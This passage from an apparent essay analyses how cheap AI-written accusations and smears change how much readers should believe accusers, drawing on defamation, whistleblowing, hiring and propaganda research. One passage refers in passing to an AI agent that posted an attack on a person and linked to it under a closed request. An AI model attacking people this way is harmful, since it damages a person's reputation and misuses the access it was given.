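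Strict law can silence honest employees because courts make mistakes. An employee who truthfully reports a dirty kitchen may lose in court, and if the damages are ruinous, keeping quiet is safer. Suppose the 12 honest employees with bad news all keep quiet, as do the mildly resentful ones, and only the 20 bitter employees still talk. They condemn every restaurant they ever worked for, 16 good and four bad. A restaurant with a bad review then has a 20% chance of being bad, the same as any other restaurant. The law has halved the number of false reviews, from 32 to 16, but the remaining bad reviews are useless because the people still willing to speak are the angriest rather than the best informed.

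Arbel and Mungan (2023), in *Defamation with Bayesian Audiences*, find that moderate regulation of speech does better than either extreme. They compare this to a Laffer curve, in which tax revenue is low when tax rates are either very low or very high. Practical and legal limits can put the ideal level of regulation out of reach, and they find that the law should then be laxer than it would be if readers believed whatever they heard. An earlier version, Mungan and Arbel's *Regulating Information with Bayesian Audiences* (2019), finds that moderate penalties are often best even where strict ones could stop every false statement. The good outcome, in which only people with something true to say speak, depends on how accurate the courts are.

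Arbel and Mungan's model therefore only partly supports the view that a flood of accusations would be harmless. Smears in the model do lose force as penalties weaken, but Arbel and Mungan count very weak penalties as a failure, because readers can no longer learn much from what anybody tells them. In the restaurant example, the patrons who ignored 32 lies also ignored 20 true warnings from employees and ate 20 bad dinners.

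### Readers have to notice that false accusations are more common

The formula uses the actual false-accusation rate, but customers can only use the rate they assume. If the rate has risen from 1% to 20% and customers have not noticed, they will still think an accused contractor is 76% likely to be guilty, when the correct figure is 14%. Until customers correct this mistake, targets face many more false accusations, and each one is believed as much as before.

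Arbel and Mungan think a vague sense that the law has changed is enough to make readers adjust how much they believe accusations, and that famous libel cases and political campaigns can create that sense. News about AI-written text could presumably do the same. But readers with only a vague sense of the change don't know how much to adjust, and the amount matters a great deal. Customers who guess that false accusations have doubled, from 1% to 2%, will still believe an accusation 61% of the time.

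Readers may learn little from experience about how often accusations are false. They find out that an accusation was false only if somebody disproves it and the news reaches them, and for most accusations neither happens. Unresolved accusations can easily pass for true. Pluto deals with this by publishing his statistics, whereas someone running a real smear campaign will do everything possible to hide that the accusations are part of one.

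Readers also need to know how often accusations against the kind of person under attack are false. Those who follow politics know that people accuse senators of all sorts of things, and can discount the next accusation. Most people have seen far fewer published attacks on private individuals. When a long, detailed post appears about a contractor or a volunteer programmer, a reader may reasonably think that nobody would write so much about an unknown person without some cause. That was a sensible inference when such posts took an afternoon's work, and people may take years to give it up. If so, private individuals, whom AI has newly exposed to these attacks, will benefit from readers' skepticism later than politicians and celebrities do.

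Readers who do know the rate may still fail to act on it. Arbel and Mungan consider whether falsehoods are "sticky", meaning that people keep believing them despite good reasons for doubt. They accept that if lies stuck completely, only the number of lies would matter, because people would not grow more skeptical as lies became more common. They think this very unlikely, since people deal every day with exaggeration in advertising, election campaigns and dating. That is a fair reply to the claim that lies stick completely, but it leaves open how sticky a serious accusation is. They also cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which telling people that a speaker had a financial reason to lie made them more likely to believe the speaker.

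Readers can also make the opposite mistake. If they think the rate is 60% when it is really 1%, they will dismiss accusations that are true three times out of four.

### Readers have to know who is speaking

This section has so far used a single false-accusation rate, but sensible readers use different rates for different sources. They might assume that anonymous accounts accuse innocent contractors 60% of the time, and that named former employees do so 1% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, an anonymous post should leave them 5% sure that the contractor is guilty, and a named employee's accusation should leave them 76% sure. Discounting works best this way, because a flood of anonymous posts does no harm and a real witness can still persuade readers. Arbel and Mungan cite research suggesting that people do make such distinctions, for example by trusting news stories less when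 they rely on anonymous sources.

An attacker's obvious response is to impersonate a source that people trust. The fake newscast about Sherrod Brown did this by attributing allegations to a real former intern of his. Viewers who were rightly sceptical of anonymous posts had no reason to doubt her. As long as the deception holds, viewers will give an accusation a 76% chance of being true when it deserves 5%.

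Readers may eventually learn that many accusations are fake, but they then have to discount every accusation from the same kind of source. Suppose named former employees have made 395 accusations, of which 300 are true, and impostors add another 605 false ones. Only 30% of the 1,000 accusations that appear to come from former employees are now true. A reader who cannot spot the impostors should assign each accusation a 30% chance of being true, including those from real employees. The attackers can then impersonate customers or inspectors instead. Readers may learn to discount those accusations too, but only after believing them for a while.

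Readers may also never fully learn that a source consistently lies. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022) models readers who receive an endless series of messages from one source, which may either always report honestly or keep making things up. Although the readers are perfectly rational and have unlimited time, under some conditions they learn only part of the truth, and they can disagree forever, with some of them acting on a mistaken view. The model fits a regular publisher, such as a website posing as a local newspaper, better than it fits a single post by a stranger.

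### Fifty accusations may come from one accuser

Each patron in the restaurant example hears from one employee, but readers facing a flood of accusations may see many against the same person and have to decide whether each one is a separate piece of evidence.

At the false-accusation rate of 20%, one accusation should leave customers 14% sure of a contractor's guilt. If a second accusation comes from somebody with no connection to the first, the formula applies again, starting from 14%, and belief rises to 32%. A third takes it to 59%, a fourth to 81% and a fifth to 93%. These conclusions would be reasonable if five people had come forward separately, but if one agent wrote all five posts, the last four add no evidence and belief should stay at 14%. Readers who discount each accusation correctly but miscount the accusers can therefore end up almost certain that an innocent contractor is guilty.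 Five accusations should leave belief unchanged only at a false-accusation rate of 60%, where a single accusation has no effect either.

This mistake weakens the case more than the others, because it gives the advantage back to whoever can produce the most accusations. The ease of generating accusations, which was supposed to make readers sceptical, also makes it easy to create the appearance of many witnesses.

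Pluto's bots contradict one another, so nobody could take their thousands of insults for the testimony of thousands of people who know Maeve. (Some readers might still reject every insult and come away feeling that something must be wrong with her.) An attacker who wants people to believe an accusation will instead have many different witnesses tell the same story. In Stephenson's novel, people come to doubt the bots' random abuse, but they believe a consistent online hoax, described by Tamez and Loof, that terrorists have destroyed the town of Moab, Utah.

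Readers could protect themselves by counting accusers separately only when they can tell them apart, and treating fifty anonymous posts as one. That would be right if a single agent were attacking a contractor, but wrong if fifty of his customers had found the same fault in their houses and all wanted to stay anonymous.

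## The case that honest accusers pay for the disbelief

Online readers often can't tell a bookkeeper who saw a contractor's bribes from a stranger who invented them, so if they discount the stranger's accusation, they discount the bookkeeper's too. In the contractor example, when the false-accusation rate rises from 1% to 20%, belief in an accusation falls from 76% to 14%, including for the 300 accusations that are true.

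If customers leave only the contractors they think are more likely guilty than not, that fall saves the 95 innocent contractors who would have lost their customers at the 1% rate. It also saves the 300 guilty ones, so the honest warnings about them have no effect. Guilty people can also exploit the disbelief by dismissing a genuine recording as an AI fake.

This can happen even when readers are reasonable, because 14% is the correct estimate for an accusation with nothing to back it up. An honest accuser who wants to be believed more than that has to support the accusation.

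### Evidence twenty times likelier if the accusation is true

At the higher rate, a guilty contractor is only three times as likely to face an accusation as an innocent one, down from 60 times. To make up the difference, the bookkeeper needs further evidence that is 20 times as likely to turn up if her accusation is true as if it is false. Her accusation alone leaves the odds of guilt at 3 to 19, and the further evidence raises them to 60 to 19, which brings the probability of guilt back to 76%.

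A bookkeeper who kept records of payments to an inspector may have the evidence she needs. Suppose 80% of honest bookkeepers could produce such records and only 4% of liars could forge them well enough to pass. That gives the factor of 20, but it depends heavily on how hard forgery is. If software lets 40% of liars produce a convincing record, the factor drops to two and belief in her accusation reaches only 24%. She then needs a record that the bank will confirm, and a customer reading her post can't get that confirmation, though an investigator may be able to.

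An anonymous labourer who saw envelopes change hands has no documents to prove it. He can give dates, names and the layout of the site office, and such detail used to make an account more credible because a liar had to work to invent it. Now an AI agent can invent it for the liar. If 90% of honest accusers and 60% of liars write detailed accounts, the detail raises belief in an accusation from 14% to 19%. The labourer has a much better chance of being believed if he can point to something other people can test. If he says that the foundations at a certain address are half the required depth, an engineer can measure them, and the result doesn't depend on who he is.

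An apprentice who says the contractor assaulted her when they were alone may have no documents or measurements to offer as evidence. She may have only her testimony, which is the same accusation that readers have already discounted. *Incredible Women* (2017), a legal article about rape allegations, describes a "credibility discount" that accusers already face, including from prosecutors, and treats it as a form of discrimination. That discount is much older than chatbots and isn't based on a careful estimate of how many accusations are false. But a flood of fabricated accusations would give people who already disbelieved women like the apprentice a respectable reason to keep doing so.

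A fair-minded reader also could not easily look up how much to discount an accuser's claim. Lee and Suen (2020) note in *Credibility of Crime Allegations* that estimates of the share of sexual crime reports that are false range from 1.5% to 90%. They also cite estimates that 64% to 96% of victims never report the crime, largely because they expect people not to believe them.

### What a name is worth, and who can afford to sign it

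The bookkeeper could sign the accusation with her name, which is a costly signal if liars have more to lose by signing. Suppose that convincing customers is worth $2,000 to an accuser, honest or not. A liar who signs has a 30% chance of being exposed and losing $20,000 in damages and earnings, an expected loss of $6,000. An honest accuser has perhaps a 2% chance of losing the same amount through a court's mistake, an expected loss of $400. Only honest accusers therefore gain by signing, so readers can trust a signed accusation.

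Retaliation undermines this because the contractor can sack the bookkeeper whether or not her accusation is true. If signing gives her an even chance of losing $10,000 in wages, her expected cost rises from $400 to $5,400 and she is better off saying nothing. The liar's cost stays at $6,000 if he has no job with the contractor to lose.

People who know of the most serious wrongdoing often risk the most by reporting it. The bookkeeper knows about the payments because she works in the contractor's office, where she depends on him for her wages and her next reference. She may also be one of only two people who could have known. A contractor who has paid bribes for ten years has more to hide than one who did it once, and more reason to make an example of her. Lee and Suen cite a study of 86 state workers in which 62% said their employers had retaliated after they responded to harassment. Coming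 forward can also expose unrelated facts about the accuser. After a student reported a rape, Brigham Young University learned that she used illegal drugs and suspended her for it.

The possibility of a lawsuit can nevertheless help honest accusers. Hemel and Porat argue that the "warming effect" of liability may increase the amount of speech as well as its quality, because some people who would have thought it pointless to speak now find it worthwhile. The bookkeeper loses this benefit when most of the accusations around hers come from agents that nobody can trace and sue, though she can still be sued if she signs her accusation.

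Honest accusers might regain some of that trust under Hemel and Porat's idea of letting speakers choose which defamation rules apply to them. The bookkeeper could promise to pay $50,000 if a court found that she had lied, and few liars would risk making the same promise. But the promise's value depends on how well the court can detect lies, and it is worthless from someone who doesn't have $50,000. A wealthy competitor of the contractor could make it more convincingly than his bookkeeper could.

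### How acting on every report can silence people

An accuser who convinces the authorities in private may still reveal her identity if they act. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) model this in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* with three parties: someone who can intervene, someone who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who sees what happens but can't prove it. In the contractor's case, these would be a regulator, the contractor and the bookkeeper.

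If the regulator inspects the contractor's sites whenever the bookkeeper complains and never otherwise, the contractor will know from any inspection that she complained. He can therefore threaten to fire her if an inspection happens. If the threat works, she stays silent, no inspection comes, and he never has to carry it out. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, a later version of the paper, concludes that authorities who respond too readily to reports shut down communication altogether.

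The regulator therefore has to weaken the connection between complaints and inspections. It might inspect 20% of contractors when nobody has complained and 30% when somebody has. An inspection is then only one and a half times as likely after a complaint, so the contractor learns little from it about whether anyone complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's rule of thumb is to get monitors complaining first, then scale up enforcement without making an intervention any more revealing. Here the regulator could double both figures, to 40% and 60%. They show that such reports alone can be used to put limits on how much corruption there is, even when some monitors have reasons to lie.

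By the same logic, a flood of false complaints could help conceal the bookkeeper's identity. A contractor inspected after twenty anonymous complaints can't conclude that she wrote one of them. But a regulator with twenty complaints about every contractor will look for the ones with strong evidence, and strong evidence tends to identify its source. If only two people ever handled the payment records, submitting those records comes close to identifying her. Anonymity therefore protects her less as the regulator relies more on documents to sort true complaints from false ones.

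### When a second accuser stops helping

People without documents used to be able to make up the factor of 20 by finding others with the same story. At a false-accusation rate of 20%, three more independent accusations are more than enough. This works without a payment record or a measurable foundation, as long as the contractor has wronged several people. But machine-written copies add no evidence, and once readers can't tell them from new witnesses' accusations, they have to treat the real accusations as possible copies.

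Lee and Suen describe a case in which a lack of corroboration delayed an arrest. In 2008, Pennsylvania authorities told a young man who had accused the football coach Jerry Sandusky of abuse that they needed more victims before they could charge Sandusky. They arrested him only after a witness made a second report in 2010.

In Lee and Suen's model, the police act only if two people accuse the same man. Real victims and liars lose the same by reporting and gain the same from an arrest, so they differ only in how likely they think a second accusation is. A victim knows that the man is guilty, and because many sexual offenders repeat their crimes, she thinks it fairly likely that he has another victim. A liar, who knows that he is innocent, has less reason to expect another accuser.

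Each potential accuser can report now or wait to see whether somebody else does. Waiting avoids the harm of making a report that leads nowhere. But reporting at once encourages any other accuser to come forward, which matters more to someone who believes there is another. Victims are more likely than liars to believe this, so they speak first more often. If a victim puts the chance of another victim at 60%, a liar puts the chance of another liar at 20%, and neither minds a delay, then in the model 45% of victims and 17% of liars report without waiting. An early report is therefore more believable than it would be if liars spoke up as readily as victims. A report made only after somebody else's is less believable than an early one, which is hard on victims who waited because they had a lot to lose.

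This depends on liars fearing that nobody will back them up, but a liar with an AI agent can write the second accusation himself. In the model, he no longer has to guess whether another accuser exists. A rule requiring two accusations would then barely hinder him, while an honest victim who happened to be the only one would still not be believed.

Keeping accusations secret until a second one arrives may not solve the problem. By 2017 eight universities had adopted Callisto, a reporting system that holds a student's allegation until another student names the same person. Lee and Suen found that two reports made through such a system are less credible than two made in the open. "Once you seal an allegation, you kill the encouragement effect," Lee told the American Economic Association. A sealed report can't encourage anyone else to come forward, so victims lose their particular reason to go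 first. Someone could also easily defeat a version open to the public by inventing two accusers, although verifying each student's identity would make the system harder to fool.

### Offenders who stop at one victim

Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, reach a more pessimistic result about corroboration in a model where the offender chooses how many offences to commit. They start from a common practice in firms, which may dismiss someone for several accusations taken together even if none is convincing alone. The arithmetic seems to support this practice, since a judge who is 80% sure of each of two unconnected offences should be 96% sure that the accused committed at least one.

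But an offender who knows that two accusations will ruin him and one will not has good reason to stop at one offence. The witness to that offence then expects nobody to support her, and because retaliation is worse when the accused gets off, she may well keep quiet. Someone who saw nothing but has a grudge can reckon that the other potential witness may have seen something and will back up a false accusation. Combining accusations in this way therefore makes reports less reliable. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (2019), Pei and Strulovici found that reports become "arbitrarily uninformative" when the punishment is very large compared with the gain from the offence, and they suggested a smaller punishment as one remedy.

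The authorities could also make the chance of punishment proportional to the number of accusations, so that one accusation leads to punishment half as often as two. Witnesses then depend less on each other, and their reports carry more information. Pei and Strulovici find that this rule is best only if false accusers are fairly rare and the authorities can tolerate many wrongful punishments. Otherwise, it is best to punish only when both witnesses accuse.

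The model's truthfulness index falls as more people are willing to accuse falsely. If an authority accepts that 20% of the people it punishes will be innocent, and the index is 5, the proportional rule can limit offending to about 0.65 offences per potential offender, out of a possible two. When the index is 3 or lower, the best rule requires both witnesses, and there are 0.8 offences per potential offender. AI lets spiteful people pose as witnesses, which would have much the same effect as lowering the index, even though it doesn't make anyone more spiteful.

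In this model, the offender never commits more than one offence, so only one of the two witnesses can have seen anything. If both witnesses must accuse him, an accusation from the one who did see an offence has no effect unless the other accuses him without having seen one.

Pei and Strulovici model an offender who calculates, whereas Lee and Suen have in mind offenders who repeat their crimes largely out of habit or compulsion, though they say their main results hold if the offender can choose. A contractor who bribes inspectors on every job will leave many witnesses, so corroboration can be effective against him until fake accusations swamp it. Even without fake accusations, corroboration is weaker against someone who carefully picks a single victim.

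### What happened to job applications

These results are all theoretical, and none of the models includes a machine that writes accusations. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to job applications when they began to take almost no effort to write. They used records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The records covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT was released during this period, in November 2022, and the site introduced its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

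Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely it engaged with the specific job. They gave no points for tailoring when a worker had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere. The site's click records also showed how long workers spent on most applications.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote more closely tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have understood this. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Scores had risen, especially for proposals written with the site's tool, but they no longer predicted who would do the job well. Workers who spent more time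 on a proposal with the tool tended to get lower scores. Applications per job had roughly doubled, from 29 to 63.

Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so applicants who wrote their own proposals carefully got less credit for it. To estimate who lost, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Hiring fell most, by 24%, among able workers who couldn't afford to charge less. Employers were about as well off as before, because they paid lower wages for weaker workers.

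Those losses are simulated and describe an extreme case. In the real market, a good proposal lost less than half of its value in dollars. The fall in value is observed, but it comes from comparing different periods, and other things also changed in those years. The timing supports the explanation, since the fall began soon after ChatGPT appeared and deepened once the site had its own tool.

The study supports the honest accuser's complaint on one important point. When readers can't tell which texts took effort, they stop rewarding effort, and the people whose effort meant something lose out. But the value of a proposal came almost entirely from the effort behind it. Galdin and Silbert point out that a text written in under two minutes is, in itself, little evidence of ability. An accusation can contain facts that readers can check no matter how little effort went into writing it, such as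 the depth of a foundation. So the bookkeeper with payment records should lose less than a good freelancer did, and the apprentice with only her testimony might lose more.

Employers on the site also had to choose an applicant or leave the job undone, and they usually found out within days whether they had chosen well. People who read an accusation can ignore it, and they may never learn whether it was true. They may take longer than the employers to start discounting accusations and to notice if they have discounted them too much.

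### Accusers with a newspaper behind them

In 2026 investigative journalists worried that the same thing would happen to their work. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* warns that fabricated news could "inoculate" society against what real investigations reveal. Its leading example is a company, run by three Australian brothers, that bought dozens of legitimate news publications and filled them with thousands of articles under more than 50 bylines. After the news site Futurism asked about the bylines, the company deleted dozens of author profiles and later admitted that the bylines did not belong to real people.

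The warning is plausible, but it is a prediction. It also depends on people who come across fake reporters or machine-written filler then distrusting a newspaper's exposé of a corrupt official. They might instead become more attached to the newspapers they already trust.

That possibility is the best reply to the fear that honest accusers will be disbelieved. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the French investigative journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found about 75 AI-generated news sites by May 2024 and has now found more than 15,000 in French alone. Most exist to earn advertising money, and fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Jordaan concludes that trust is now journalism's advantage, and that publishers should concentrate on verified reporting and strong fact-checking.

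A careful newspaper could help the bookkeeper a great deal. If its checks let through 80% of true accusations and 4% of false ones, a true accusation is 20 times as likely to be published as a false one, which is the factor she needs. She would also risk giving her name only to an editor, who could confirm that she worked where she says she did without printing her name for the contractor to see. Readers who had stopped believing anonymous posts would still have a reason to believe her.

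Fakers also exploit trusted names. In *Responding to Deepfakes (3/3)*, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) says it identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries who were targeted by deepfakes between December 2023 and December 2025. The Institute for Security Studies' *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists* also describes people using AI to impersonate professional reporters and make false stories more credible. Readers who think to look for the story on the outlet's own site can protect themselves.

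The more serious difficulty is getting an editor's attention. In *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, Nuñez interviews Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at a small Toronto magazine who liked to give new writers a chance. When he looked into a promising pitch, he found that its writer had published invented quotations, probably produced with AI, in several well-known outlets. Asked how this had affected how he handles pitches, he called the experience "a bit disastrous". He was talking about freelancers, but whistleblowers also often have to approach an editor as strangers.

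Editors also have limited time. An editor with 400 hours to check accusations against contractors, at ten hours each, can check 40. If she picks them at random, about 30 of the 40 are true when the false-accusation rate is 1%, but only five or six are true when it is 20%, so an honest accuser's chance of having her story checked falls from about one in ten to one in 55. A sensible editor would instead start with the people who sent documents and gave their names, so she would check the bookkeeper's story before the apprentice's.

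## Do cheaper accusations reach more readers, and does AI make answering them cheap too?

Ordinary readers are as short of time as editors. The contractor's customers will not read 1,000 posts about him, however easy the posts are to write. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made this point about falsehoods in general in *Misinformation reloaded?*, when many commentators expected language models to flood the internet with them. They argued that writing more falsehoods leads to more reading of them only if falsehoods are scarce or people want more than they can already find, and they thought neither was true. In their view, misinformation was free and plentiful, and much of it went unnoticed. A small group of very active users read most of it, and they sought it out because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. AI therefore had "very little room to operate", since the hard part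 was reaching people, and a text generator does not make that easier. They added that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies and that other countries might fare worse.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that, as they had expected, the large effects many people had predicted from AI did not happen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* also treats distribution as the limiting factor.

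In Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. They posted it through 470 pages, accounts and groups, which reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. One person with a language model could now write that much, but would still need a similar network of pages, accounts and groups to distribute it.

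### When hardly anyone has written about the target

The argument about demand fits politics better than the contractor's case. There were already plenty of falsehoods about senators before AI, but there may have been none about the contractor. Few people want to read about him, but those who do are thinking of hiring him and will read whatever they find.

Suppose that 20 accurate web pages mention the contractor, and that a customer who searches for his name reads five pages at random. If someone adds one accusation, she has a 24% chance of seeing it. If someone adds 20, she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one. If someone adds 1,000, nearly all the pages she reads will be accusations. She still reads only five pages, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would predict, but what she reads has changed, and most of that change came from the first 20 accusations.

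Real search engines rank results rather than choosing them at random, so a new site that nobody links to may appear far down the list. An accuser can get around this by posting where the intended readers are already looking, as the agent did when it linked to its attack under the request that Shambaugh had closed. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024), Renée DiResta describes the "reply guy", a fake account that echoes other people's posts, as the most common kind of AI-run account on X. Such an account needs no followers, because people reading the original post can see its reply.

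### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real operation before and after it began using AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian-linked influence campaign. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. From 20 September its operators used a language model to rewrite them, which was revealed by some of the model's notes left in the published text. The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

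After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues measured this against the busier part of the earlier period, because output had dropped in the two months before the change and including those months would have inflated the figure. They could not rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time. The operators had been copying and pasting before, which takes little work, so the figure probably understates how much AI increases the output of someone who used to write every word.

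The researchers tested the persuasiveness of ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 American adults. Participants read an article and said how much they agreed with its main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period's articles they read. The operators therefore seem to have increased their output without making it noticeably less persuasive, although a survey using 20 articles could miss a small drop in persuasiveness.

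The survey showed people the articles, so it can't establish how many would have come across them otherwise, and the study of DC Weekly did not count the site's readers. The study does describe how a few of the site's stories spread. DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly accusations of Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including some members of Congress, repeated the claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the many rewritten news articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. Someone attacking the contractor could use AI in the same way, by filling a fake local newspaper with hundreds of dull articles and adding one about bribes.

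### What fact-checkers are seeing

More recently, *What's the harm?* (5 October 2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that 24% of what the charity checks is AI-generated, up from 8%. There was evidently more room for AI-generated fakes than Simon, Altay and Mercier thought, at least as replacements for those made with older methods. But the share could rise without people seeing more fakes, if forgers who used to edit photographs by hand have switched to image generators. The share also depends on what Full Fact chooses to check.

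*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which Full Fact wrote with the University of Westminster, examines 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026. People across the country saw them tens of millions of times. The researchers judged that 46 of the items (41%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm such as unrest, fraud or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or none. These are judgements of potential harm, and the report describes its sample as a snapshot.

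The researchers found only one case in which they thought a specific individual could have suffered abuse serious enough to affect their health or behaviour. But fact-checkers mostly look at claims that many people have seen, so they would probably never notice a post that lost the contractor three jobs. Full Fact also found only a weak link between how widely an item spread and how much harm it might do.

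Machine-made stories can find a large audience. Full Fact's *Revealed* describes 11 Facebook accounts, most of them apparently run from Vietnam, that posted invented stories about British politicians. Just over 100 posts drew more than 380,000 reactions. One, which claimed that Nigel Farage had rescued a failing dog shelter, drew 40,000 likes and loves. Most of the stories were flattering, so they are weak evidence of how far an accusation would have spread. They also fit the argument about demand, since Farage's admirers were presumably glad to read them, whereas stories about a building contractor have no such ready audience.

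### Answering 1,000 accusations at five minutes each

If AI cuts the time for each answer from two hours to five minutes, answering the 1,000 accusations in the earlier example takes about 83 hours instead of 2,000. At $30 an hour, each answer costs $2.50 instead of $60. That is still 25 times the 10 cents the accuser paid for each accusation, and the accuser can buy another 1,000 for $100. But a target with 100 hours available could now answer all of the first 1,000 instead of 50.

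The lower price also makes answering worthwhile. An answer that prevents $10 of harm now costs $2.50 instead of $60, so a target who answered all 1,000 accusations would come out $7,500 ahead. Answering would stop being worthwhile only if each answer prevented less than an eighth of the $20 of harm that an accusation does.

AI may also reduce the number of answers the contractor has to write. He can have a language model group reworded posts by the claims they share. If the 1,000 posts contain only 20 different claims, he can answer them all in 40 hours, at two hours per claim, and link to those answers wherever the claims appear.

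### How well AI writes corrections

Whether a usable answer takes five minutes depends on how good AI is at answering accusations. The largest trial is in X's Community Notes, where volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but people still do all the rating.

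Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the daily number of helpful notes rose by 86% in the first year. In June 2026, a single AI writer built by the company produced 52% of them. When both it and another writer proposed a note on the same post, and it did not later withdraw its own, its note came first 60% of the time. The researchers work on Community Notes and are assessing their own product, though the company publishes the AI writer's code and the Community Notes data.

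Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. Among politically centrist raters, the AI notes scored about 10 percentage points higher for helpfulness. Raters who objected to a note marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%), though these are raters' opinions and nobody checked each note against the facts. Raters who objected were more likely to say that an AI note was not needed (37% against 26%), often because the program had treated a joke or a personal opinion as a factual claim.

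The AI notes had the clearest advantage on health claims and conspiracy theories, which many reliable sources cover. No comparable sources exist on whether a particular contractor paid a particular inspector.

Faster note-writing has also revealed a shortage of people to rate the notes. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict in June had fewer. Of the posts on which the company's AI writer submitted a note, only about one in ten ended up with one from it that was rated helpful. The writer therefore screens out many posts that too few people have seen, because notes on them would never collect enough ratings. An accusation read by 300 of the contractor's neighbours would be screened out for this reason.

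AI can also correct people in conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that tailored dialogues with a chatbot substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and that a single tailored message works too. The effect persisted when the researchers cut the chatbot's replies to half their length or told participants that it was trying to persuade them. It shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to argue without facts or evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends this to recent events, about which the chatbot had less settled information. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, a dialogue raised participants' trust in the official explanation. These results are encouraging for targets who have evidence. But the participants had agreed to join a study, whereas a customer who has just read about the bribes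 has no reason to discuss them with a chatbot.

The same programs make mistakes when little reliable information is available. Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors. X's chatbot Grok mistook an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances for a real scene. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing the article Full Fact had since published. This suggests that some apparently cheap AI fact-checking depends on expensive work by people, which the AI then repeats. The AI will have no published fact-check about the contractor to repeat.

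### Work that AI leaves to the target

Writing drafts and searching public sources now take much less work, but finding out what happened on a building site three years ago is no easier if the only record is a former foreman's memory. Even if AI searched the contractor's emails, he would still have to phone the foreman.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 accusations take five minutes each to answer and the other 100 still take two hours each. The total is then 275 hours, and the 100 difficult accusations take up 200 of them. An accuser who notices which ones go unanswered for longest can write more of that kind. The contractor also has to check what the AI drafts for him, and five minutes leaves little time to catch a wrong date.

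The contractor then has to get his answers to the people who read the accusations. Simon, Altay and Mercier's point about attention applies to him too, because writing 1,000 replies does not make anybody read them. A Community Note avoids this problem by appearing under the post itself, and Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. But even in the largest and fastest of the lists that supply AI writers with posts to check, the typical post was three hours old by the time it was listed. People who had already read it may never see the note. The contractor also cannot attach a note to a stranger's blog or to a message in a neighbourhood group.

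Readers expect an accused person to deny the charge whether or not it is true, so a denial alone is weak evidence. AI can make the denial more fluent, but it can do the same for a guilty contractor. *Just the Facts* found that chatbots still changed minds after revealing their aim, which suggests that an obvious motive need not ruin an argument built on good evidence. But those chatbots had nothing personal at stake and were discussing events with an extensive public record. A bank's confirmation that no payment took place would help the contractor far more than a better-written denial, and AI cannot supply that confirmation.

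### Whether one error is enough

*Brandolini's Law*, an online dictionary entry, describes an objection to the idea that refutation takes a lot of effort. Elliot Temple, the founder of a philosophy called Critical Fallibilism, holds that criticising is generally easier than creating, because one decisive error refutes an idea however much work went into it. He thinks people believe otherwise because they imagine arguments as a points contest, in which a critic must cancel out every point in an idea's favour. On this view, "Source?" is a complete reply to an unsupported claim and takes less effort than making up the lie.

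This works well when an accusation names a site where the contractor never worked, and AI should make such errors easier to find, especially in long, detailed posts.

It works much less well against the general charge that the contractor bribes inspectors. He has to defend the claim that he never does, and one proven bribe would refute it. The rule that one decisive error settles the matter therefore helps the accuser here.

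The dictionary entry allows for two exceptions: a clear counter-example is not always available, and exposing a fabricated source can take real research. Both problems are common in the accusations AI makes easy to write, such as guesses about motive and charges backed by a forged invoice. A reader replied to Temple's essay *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* that a criticism can itself be criticised, so nobody can be certain it is decisive. An accuser's AI agent can write a counter-criticism within minutes, whether or not it is sound.

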